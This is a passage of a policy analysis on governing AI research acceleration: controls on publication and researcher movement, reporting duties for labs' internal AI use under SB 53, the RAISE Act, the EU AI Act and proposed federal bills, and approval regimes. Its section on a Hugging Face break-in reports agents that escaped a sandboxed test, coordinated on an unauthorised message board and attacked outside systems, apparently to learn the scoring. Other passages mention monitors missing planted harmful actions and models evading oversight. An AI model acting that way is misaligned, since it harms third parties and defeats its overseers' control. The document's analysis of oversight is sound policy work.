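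Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They concede that a handful of people working on an alternative approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Their estimate, from 2025, is a weaker guide now that AI agents do so much of the work. A secret project may need far fewer people, although the agents need chips that inspectors could find.

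The draft acknowledges its drawbacks and the lack of political will for it. In the United States, it would also have to comply with the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend than one on teaching or publishing. Unlike the other two options, a working ban would slow the leading lab directly.

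### How enforceable these rules are

| Question | Review before publication | Compulsory publication | Treaty ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | Good, but only once the paper is out | Poor without auditors inside the lab | Fair for large projects, poor for small ones |
| Ease of counting | Papers are easy to count, their importance isn't | Good for computing power, poor for completeness | Poor; officials would count people and chips instead |
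| Ability to withhold | Only until the first copy appears | A regulator could cut computing time for labs that don't publish | Good for large-scale experiments, poor for ideas |
| Parties to watch | Tens of thousands of authors | A few labs | Labs and researchers in every country |
| Speed of evasion | Minutes | Weeks, by leaving out details that matter | Probably months for large projects, less for small ones |

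Compulsory publication comes closest to meeting the conditions that make chips governable, because it concerns a few companies and a measurable share of their computing power. An auditor could still fail to notice that an otherwise accurate paper omits the one setting that makes its method work. Review is weakest against evasion, because an author can post a paper anonymously or send it to a co-author abroad, and the government cannot recall it.

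## Controls on researchers and their movement

Government review can hold back a paper, but the researchers who wrote it can still take what they know to another employer or country. AI Futures Project lists AI researchers among the possible targets of a pacing policy but does not develop the idea. Most of the tools for controlling researchers already exist. Governments decide who may enter the country, whom companies may teach and whom their citizens may work for, while companies use contracts and lawsuits against people who leave.

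### How few researchers there are and how often they move

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone; they needed contact with someone who had already built the laser. Training a large AI model takes similar know-how. An experienced researcher can often tell early that a run is going wrong, and remembers which promising ideas failed, information that labs rarely publish.

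Few people have this experience. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a count by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In August 2026, Zeki Data found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies, which may be an undercount. The few hundred whom Scher and colleagues considered critical to frontier development would be a small fraction of them.

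Staff at frontier labs often move between direct competitors. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An earlier survey by the investment firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) reported, found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years and OpenAI 67%. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likens the frontier labs to one connected ecosystem, so a method that only one American lab knows may not stay there long.

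Many of these researchers began their training in China. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that half of the authors had taken their first degree in China and 12% in the United States. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% had taken their first degree in China, and the same share had taken it in the United States. Conference authors differ from the staff of frontier labs. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

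### Visas

Visa rules apply to foreigners who want to enter or stay in a country, and to the employers and universities that sponsor them. They are the only control on researchers that lets officials refuse someone before that person has learned anything there. Officials detect unauthorised entry or work more easily than a false statement about an applicant's ties to a foreign military.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. The government later explained that it didn't apply to people already in the country on another visa, such as students. A frontier lab that offers a researcher millions could easily afford it, but a university might give up on the hire, so the payment probably favoured the labs over academia.

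Other limits depend on the applicant's background. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions, according to The Economist. Such measures affect a large part of the supply of researchers, since non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

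So far, Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-born authors who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. But fewer seem to be arriving. The share of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who had remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Visa trouble is one possible reason, but Chinese universities and AI companies also improved a great deal in those years.

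### Rules on teaching foreigners and working for them

If an engineer in California shows controlled source code or technical data to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, American export law treats this as an export to China, and the employer needs a licence first. The rule doesn't cover colleagues who are permanent residents or refugees. Employers who sponsor an H-1B worker must state on the form whether they need such a licence, but after that the government depends largely on companies reporting their own violations.

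The deemed export rule barely applies to AI training methods. Most aren't on the control list, and the rule also exempts published work and fundamental research. Even for advanced AI chips, BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirements it introduced in October 2022. If BIS extended the rule to training methods, labs would have to divide their teams by citizenship, which would hinder research in the same way as other forms of compartmentalization. There is little public evidence of how much knowledge the existing rule has kept from spreading.

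The October 2022 rules were much stricter about Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers. US citizens, permanent residents and companies now need a licence to help develop or make chips at Chinese plants capable of advanced production, even if none of the equipment is American. Toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Investigators could find those executives' names in annual reports, but junior engineers would be harder to identify.

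A year later BIS exempted people working for companies based in the US and many allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to those employed by Chinese firms. These employees can escape the rule by changing citizenship. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a US citizen in its filings until 2025, when it listed him as Chinese. The rule's effect on China's chip output is hard to separate from that of the equipment controls that began at the same time.

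A similar ban for AI would stop Americans from working for Chinese labs, but those labs don't seem to need many of them. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions. Another 80 had a US affiliation at some point, but most were back in China by then.

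### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. Under garden leave, the employer keeps paying the employee during that time. The old employer usually notices a breach quickly, because researchers tend to announce their new jobs.

California, home to most of the American frontier labs, has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Ho guesses that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, or about 3.2-fold in six months. At that rate, the methods a researcher took to a rival after a six-month wait would be well behind the frontier, although their judgement about which experiments to run would still be useful.

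Waiting periods of this kind don't stop people from leaving. In mid-2023 Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to Zeki's data. Those figures cover the whole company, including American staff whom it can't hold to a waiting period.

The best evidence on non-competes comes from industries other than AI. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on them in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the rate at which inventors there changed employer then fell by about 8% relative to states that kept their bans. The drop was larger for specialists. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined many changes in state law and found that a typical move towards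 enforcement reduced patenting, weighted by citations, by 16–19% over the next ten years.

Economists usually count that loss of innovation as a reason to ban non-competes, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could count it as a reason to allow them. However, patents are a poor measure of progress at labs that keep their methods secret, and the effect took years to build up.

Using this lever in the United States would require Congress to override California law, and recent policy has moved against non-competes. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them, but a court in Texas blocked the ban and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. A narrow law could instead require six months' paid leave for people who have worked on frontier training. If a tenth of Zeki's 20,900 people changed employer in a year and earned $1 million each, the leave would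 cost their employers about $1 billion, which is small next to what labs spend on computing. The law would also need to exclude ordinary staff. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports a 2026 OECD finding that non-competes already cover many low-wage workers with no secrets to protect.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

A company in California can't stop its researchers from joining a rival, but it can sue if they take its files. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued the engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying its code before a planned move to OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, Li deleted his browser history and system logs and later admitted the theft in writing (PPC Land, *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*). Li has denied wrongdoing.

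Within days, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. This is harsher for a researcher than garden leave, because nobody has to pay them while they wait. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

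That early success weakened xAI's separate case against OpenAI. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that because Li had never started work at OpenAI, there was no basis for inferring that the company had used anything he took. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 and ended the case in June with the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. Lin held that asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring. Even if Li had revealed secrets in his interview presentation, passively receiving them would not have made OpenAI liable.

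Apple has got further against OpenAI, which it sued in July 2026 in a dispute over consumer hardware. By then, more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI. Apple found the alleged breach partly by luck, when it was looking through internal messages and came across a bug that had let a former engineer keep access to its servers for weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026).

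In October OpenAI agreed not to use allegedly stolen Apple trade secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI denies the claims and has countersued, alleging that an employee who returned to Apple took OpenAI's plans, which Apple denies.

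Trade-secret suits mainly catch people who copy files. It is difficult to stop a researcher who only remembers a method, because California courts reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which a company can block a former employee whose new job would make it hard not to use its secrets. Proving that a rival used the method is even harder, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model how it was trained. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, a court inferred theft partly because a start-up had working technology ten weeks after an employee left the company suing it. That inference gets weaker as AI agents make such fast development plausible without theft.

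### Travel limits in China

China's government also restricts its own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them. The same month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

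Border officers can enforce an exit ban well, but researchers can still talk to people abroad by video call. The ban also doesn't seem to have isolated Chinese researchers from the field. At NeurIPS in December 2025, papers with lead authors based in China outnumbered those from America or Europe for the first time. No public study has measured whether the limits reduced leaks or recruitment by foreign labs. The limits may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since they could find it hard to leave again.

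Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution. But Samuel Slater memorised the design of cotton-spinning machinery, left for America in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban in 1824.

### Whether restrictions strengthen rivals

The usual objection to limits on foreign researchers is that those whom one country turns away go to work for its competitors. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom the US government suspected of communism. It deported him in 1955 to China, where he led the country's missile programme. More recently, US prosecutors charged researchers of Chinese origin, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of Chinese university researchers in the US felt the government had racially profiled them.

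Companies can also move jobs abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals that couldn't get enough H-1B visas hired more people in other countries, especially Canada, India and China. Marx, Singh and Fleming found a comparable effect within the US, where Michigan's non-competes led inventors to move to states that didn't enforce them.

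Supporters of restrictions can reply that being open to foreign researchers also means training competitors. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. In the Hoover Institution's data, the DeepSeek authors with experience in the United States are the most cited.

But officials can't tell in advance who will be the next Yang. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, a ban on the whole group would have deprived American institutions of 87 researchers to keep ten from going to China, and many of the 87 might have gone there too. A blanket ban therefore looks like a bad way to slow followers. It might slow the leading American labs, which would lose staff, but it would also help labs elsewhere. Paid leave for everyone, regardless of nationality, avoids most of this problem, though a US court could do little about someone who spent the leave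 working in Beijing.

### How enforceable controls on people are

Officials can count researchers and see when they change jobs, but they can't measure what each one knows or easily find out what they tell new colleagues. A government can refuse a researcher entry, and a court can keep one out of a job for months, but neither can remove knowledge the researcher already has.

Zeki counts 20,900 people, far more than the few firms at the top of the chip supply chain, though a rule covering only those who lead frontier training would apply to many fewer people. Evading a rule on where people work can take months, especially if it means changing country or citizenship, but researchers can pass on a method in a conversation of a few minutes.

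### What automation changes

Controls on researchers cover less of AI research as AI agents do more of it. Visa rules and non-compete agreements don't apply to agents. What agents learn stays in files and model weights on the lab's servers, so controlling who can get it is a matter of computer security.

Toner and colleagues divide the human work into engineering, such as writing code and fixing crashed experiments, and science, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve computing power. AI has helped most with the engineering. The people who remain important are those who choose the direction, and each now oversees much more work than one person could do alone. If one of them changes labs, they can tell thousands of agents what to try and have results in weeks, whereas before, the new employer would have had to build a team first.

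Labs already compete for the few researchers who direct AI agents. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng left the start-up she had co-founded, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. Until then, a rule covering only those who direct the agents would be cheaper to enforce than one covering the whole workforce, and each month of delay would hold back more research. The delay would hold back almost no research if agents also took over choosing its direction.

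## Reporting duties for AI use inside labs

If AI agents do most of the research inside labs, officials learn little by watching the human researchers and need to know what the agents are doing. A reporting duty gives them some of that information without stopping the lab's work.

### What outsiders can see

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, academics test it and competitors study it, so officials can learn a lot about it even if the company tells them nothing. They don't have these sources for a model that only the lab's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Nuclear power plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before they start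 testing.

Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions than the ones labs sell. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read the company's code, launch training runs and use other models. Staff can retrain such a model every day or make several variants of it, so there may be no finished version for an official to examine.

AI companies voluntarily publish some information about their internal AI use, but each chooses which figures to release and when. OpenAI has reported how many hours its agents work, and Anthropic disclosed that staff using its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

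### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly mention internal use. The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Companies can sign an accompanying Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
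|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months | The same | None specifically for internal use |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
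| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide the quarterly summaries. These companies must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. California protects employees who report such risks, but New York's law has no equivalent clause.

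Both state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. In SB 53, it means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. Faster AI research isn't one of those kinds, so a lab that doubled its pace of research could comply without mentioning the increase.

The state penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is about the price of 29 Nvidia chips, at the rate Megaspeed paid. The European maximum is far higher, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

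### Where the duties run out

Under both state laws, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing power it uses or how much the company relies on its results, so a lab can call months of daily use an experiment rather than extensive use.

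Developers also decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. If a lab assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day, it can treat each change as minor, even if the model can do much more by March. The lab eventually submits a quarterly summary, but it doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state can independently check the summary.

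Regulators may not know whom to ask. To establish that the law applies to a company, they need to know how much computing power it has used, but they often can't demand that figure until they have shown that the law applies. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, but California has no register. A federal proposal from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights. Its main sanction is a ban on releasing models whose developers haven't complied, which would do little to deter a lab that never releases its model.

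The revenue thresholds also leave a gap, because a well-funded lab that sells nothing and uses its models only for research could stay below $500 million in revenue and never owe a quarterly summary.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model "on the market", which arguably can happen even if no customer can use the model. The Act also covers AI systems, meaning models combined with tools and an interface, once a company puts them into service, and Article 3(11) counts "own use" as putting into service. According to Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system that is put into service, the model should be treated as placed on the market. On this reading, a research agent with access to a lab's code is such a system, so the lab would owe the duties for the model inside it.

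But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exemption covers its research, though a company whose product is AI models would struggle to argue that building the next one is not essential to that product.

The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly and think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. Their reading seems the better one, but the limits of the exemptions remain untested, and recitals only guide how the law is interpreted.

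For American labs, location may matter more than any of this, because the definition refers to own use "in the Union" and a model that researchers in San Francisco run on servers in Texas isn't obviously in use in the EU. Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect officials mainly to receive a high-level description of the lab's safety process, because the Code requires the detailed model report only when the model reaches the market. The company must describe in that report how it has used the model to develop other models, but by then it has done the research.

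### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several of these problems. Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 90 days late could cost up to $90 million.

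The bill would also require every large developer to pay for an annual outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough. The bill explicitly includes internal use in the verifier's work and would give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access.

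The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, so a lab that sells nothing would escape the quarterly reports. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though better software keeps reducing the compute needed for the same capabilities. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. It would also let the government restrict internal use in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the sponsors for leaving out whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

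The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report, within seven days, evidence that a model can substantially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety. Other reportable events include attempts to evade oversight and the theft of weights. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day.

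The research trigger could miss the models it is meant to cover, because it applies to models that show this ability "when unprompted" and researchers normally tell their agents what to work on. A lab could argue that an agent that redesigned a training method on request had been prompted. The bill also doesn't ask for regular updates on how much faster the research is going.

Both bills are at an early stage. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The incident bill has one sponsor, Republican Nathaniel Moran, and went to committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

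### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. The proposal also covers models on sale if the lab uses them for sensitive work such as writing training code. They suggest reporting benchmark scores whenever a major new internal model comes into use, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Some of the tests they recommend may soon be too easy for the best models, so a comparison with the best public model may be more useful than a raw score.

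The figures below are invented. They show what one lab might send a regulator for two successive quarters.

| Subject | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** strongest model in use | Model 4, on sale since March | Model 5, unreleased |
| Lead over the best public model on a test of AI research | None | 14 points |
| Share of internal computing for running models that goes to unreleased ones | 8% | 61% |
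| **Use in research:** main tasks | Coding, filtering data | The same, plus designing experiments |
| Typical time an agent works without human direction | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| Changes to the training code | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Share of these that a person reviewed | 96% | 58% |
| **Safeguards:** planted harmful actions that monitors caught | 94% | 71% |
| **Governance:** staff with access to the strongest model | 310 | 1,900 |
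| Uses the lab prohibits | Changing its own weights, releasing code to customers | The same |

The number of unreviewed changes rose from 100 to 1,680 in three months, while the monitors got worse at catching harmful actions. An official would want to know why and could ask to see the monitoring tests. Under SB 53, the same lab could probably send a short summary concluding that Model 5 posed little catastrophic risk.

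Most of these numbers should take little work to produce, because a lab that runs thousands of agents already records what they do. The share of changes that a person reviewed is the easiest to manipulate. An engineer could approve 200 changes in an hour and all of them would count as reviewed, so Charnock and colleagues also ask how the reviewers work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the models got round those controls and also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI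 hadn't authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The public first heard about the break-in from Hugging Face, the victim. The company disclosed it on 16 July without identifying the model, according to a timeline in Agentpedia's *OpenAI Hugging Face evaluation security incident*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that day. Three days later, OpenAI was still promising a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

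The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Assuming that OpenAI understood what had happened on 13 July, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 28 July | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act | 16 July | No, since it starts in 2027 |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 18 July | Only if the Act covers an unreleased model under test |
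| FRONTIER Act | 16 July | Probably, had it been law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 20 July | Probably, had it been law |

SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in seems to have hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it was running a hacking test, though California could respond that the test didn't call for an attack on another company.

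The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of an injury. The incident bill's exception for tests applies only if the test alone caused the behaviour and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly in normal use. That would be hard to claim about agents that left the test environment.

Under a 72-hour reporting rule, the government would have learned of the incident on the day Hugging Face disclosed it, five days before OpenAI's statement. The rule would matter more for failures that stay inside a lab, because no other company would notice them. But such rules depend on clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, "reportable incident" still has no settled definition.

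### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. They can check a company's account against its records and sometimes find problems the company couldn't have reported because it didn't know about them. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

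In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had such access and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. No law requires Anthropic to disclose figures like METR's November estimate of how much progress at the company had sped up.

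OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These arrangements are weaker than Anthropic's comparison suggests, because a bank can't choose its examiners or tell them what to examine.

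The Hugging Face investigation shows what invited outsiders can achieve. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR later called for much deeper access in such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted Congress to compel such access after serious incidents, like the access US investigators get after a plane crash.

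The White House has relied on promises instead. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
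- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The outside auditor adds oversight at any company that didn't already have one. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to tell the government or the public what the auditor finds.

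### Whether reports leak secrets

Labs have reason to worry about what these reports reveal. Competitors may infer from a sudden rise in the computing power devoted to an unreleased model that a new generation is coming, and they may get ideas from a list of research tasks. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, avoid it.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts, and giving the rest to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. The sample report supports this view on training methods, since a competitor could read every row and still not know how to build Model 5. The report would reveal more about strategy, so it should probably go only to the regulator. The incident bill would exempt reports from public records requests, and the FRONTIER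 Act would limit access to officials who need it.

Confidential reports can still leak. An agency that collects them from every frontier lab becomes an attractive target for spies, and its staff may later work for one of the labs. A leak would do less damage if raw transcripts and code stayed at the lab, where inspectors could read them.

### How enforceable reporting duties are

A regulator can easily see when a registered company misses a reporting deadline, but false or incomplete reports are much harder to spot without an evaluator inside the lab or an employee who speaks up.

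Labs can count training operations, agent hours and reviewed changes, though their definitions will differ until a regulator sets them. There is no unit for measuring "extensive" use. A reporting duty also doesn't give anyone the power to withhold a model. If a company doesn't report, the regulator can fine it or ask a court to order it to report, but the agents keep working in the meantime.

Very few companies need monitoring, about as few as there are at the top of the chip supply chain. But a dishonest lab could evade a reporting duty in days by calling operational use an experiment or by splitting a large change into many small ones. Evaluators embedded in the lab would make evasion riskier, provided the company can't dismiss them for objecting.

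### Whether reporting slows anything

Reporting does not by itself limit acceleration, since a lab can truthfully report that its research has doubled in speed and then double it again. Publishing such figures might even add to the acceleration. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors who see a lab shift computing power to internal research may feel they have to do the same, which is another reason to keep the detailed numbers confidential.

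Reports might slow a lab a little by making managers more careful. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A manager who has to tell the government that people review only 58% of training changes might hire more reviewers or run fewer agents. No one has measured such an effect in AI labs.

The larger effect of reporting depends on what officials may do with the information. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, governments couldn't use a company's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting rules. They could still use the reports to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. This protection would encourage companies to be frank, but it would also make the reports harder to use as the basis for an ordinary limit on research automation.

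A government that wants to limit how labs use AI internally needs to know what normal use looks like. If every frontier lab reported quarterly figures for a year, the government could choose a threshold for human review or unsupervised running time and see in advance which companies would breach it. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what the labs choose to publish.

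## Approval before AI agents do research inside a lab

Under an approval rule, a lab needs permission before its agents start certain kinds of work, and the government can withdraw that permission. A reporting duty lets the lab keep its agents working whatever the reports show. No country yet requires a licence for AI research inside a company, so designs for an approval rule come from policy proposals, the labs' own procedures and other dangerous industries.

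### Licensing the lab or approving each use

A government could license the lab as an organisation, or it could approve each new model or use separately. Both designs have the same six parts:

| Part | Licence for the lab | Approval for each model or use |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lab starts frontier research | The lab wants to use a new model for research, or to give agents new powers |
| Application | How the lab handles security, monitoring and incidents | What the model can do, what work it will get and which systems it can reach |
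| Evidence | Inspections and the lab's record | Capability tests, and trials of whether monitors catch planted harmful actions |
| Decision-maker | An agency, every few years | The agency or assessors it has licensed, within weeks |
| Conditions | Rules for all research, such as a minimum level of security | Rules for one model, such as a person's consent to every large training run |
| Power to suspend | The agency can stop all frontier research at the lab | The agency can stop one model or one kind of work |

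Suppose a lab has just trained a model that can plan experiments, and it wants 1,900 employees to use it. With a general licence, the lab could go ahead at once. If it needed approval before using the model for research, it would first have to present its tests to the agency, which might let the model write code but not start training runs.

A general licence means less paperwork, but suspending it would shut down most of what a frontier lab does, so an agency might hesitate to use that power. Separate approvals allow a milder response, but the agency would have to handle many of them because labs change their internal models so often.

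Approval rules for AI agents could handle constant change the way American nuclear regulation does. A reactor's operator may alter the plant without prior approval if the change meets written criteria, such as not making a new type of accident possible. Similarly, a lab could keep retraining an approved model without new approval until the model's score on a test of AI research rose by a set amount, or until its agents got access to a new system.

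Aviation shows the risk of letting applicants do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying an aircraft. Late in the approval of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a flight-control program more powerful, and the FAA officials who set the pilots' training requirements didn't know. The program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI agency would be even more tempted to rely on the applicant, since most of the experts work for the labs.

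Drug regulation shows how to set a deadline for approval. A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States files its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the regulator orders a hold, so a slow official can't block a trial by doing nothing. But 30 days is a long time in AI. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it improves by about a fifth in 30 days.

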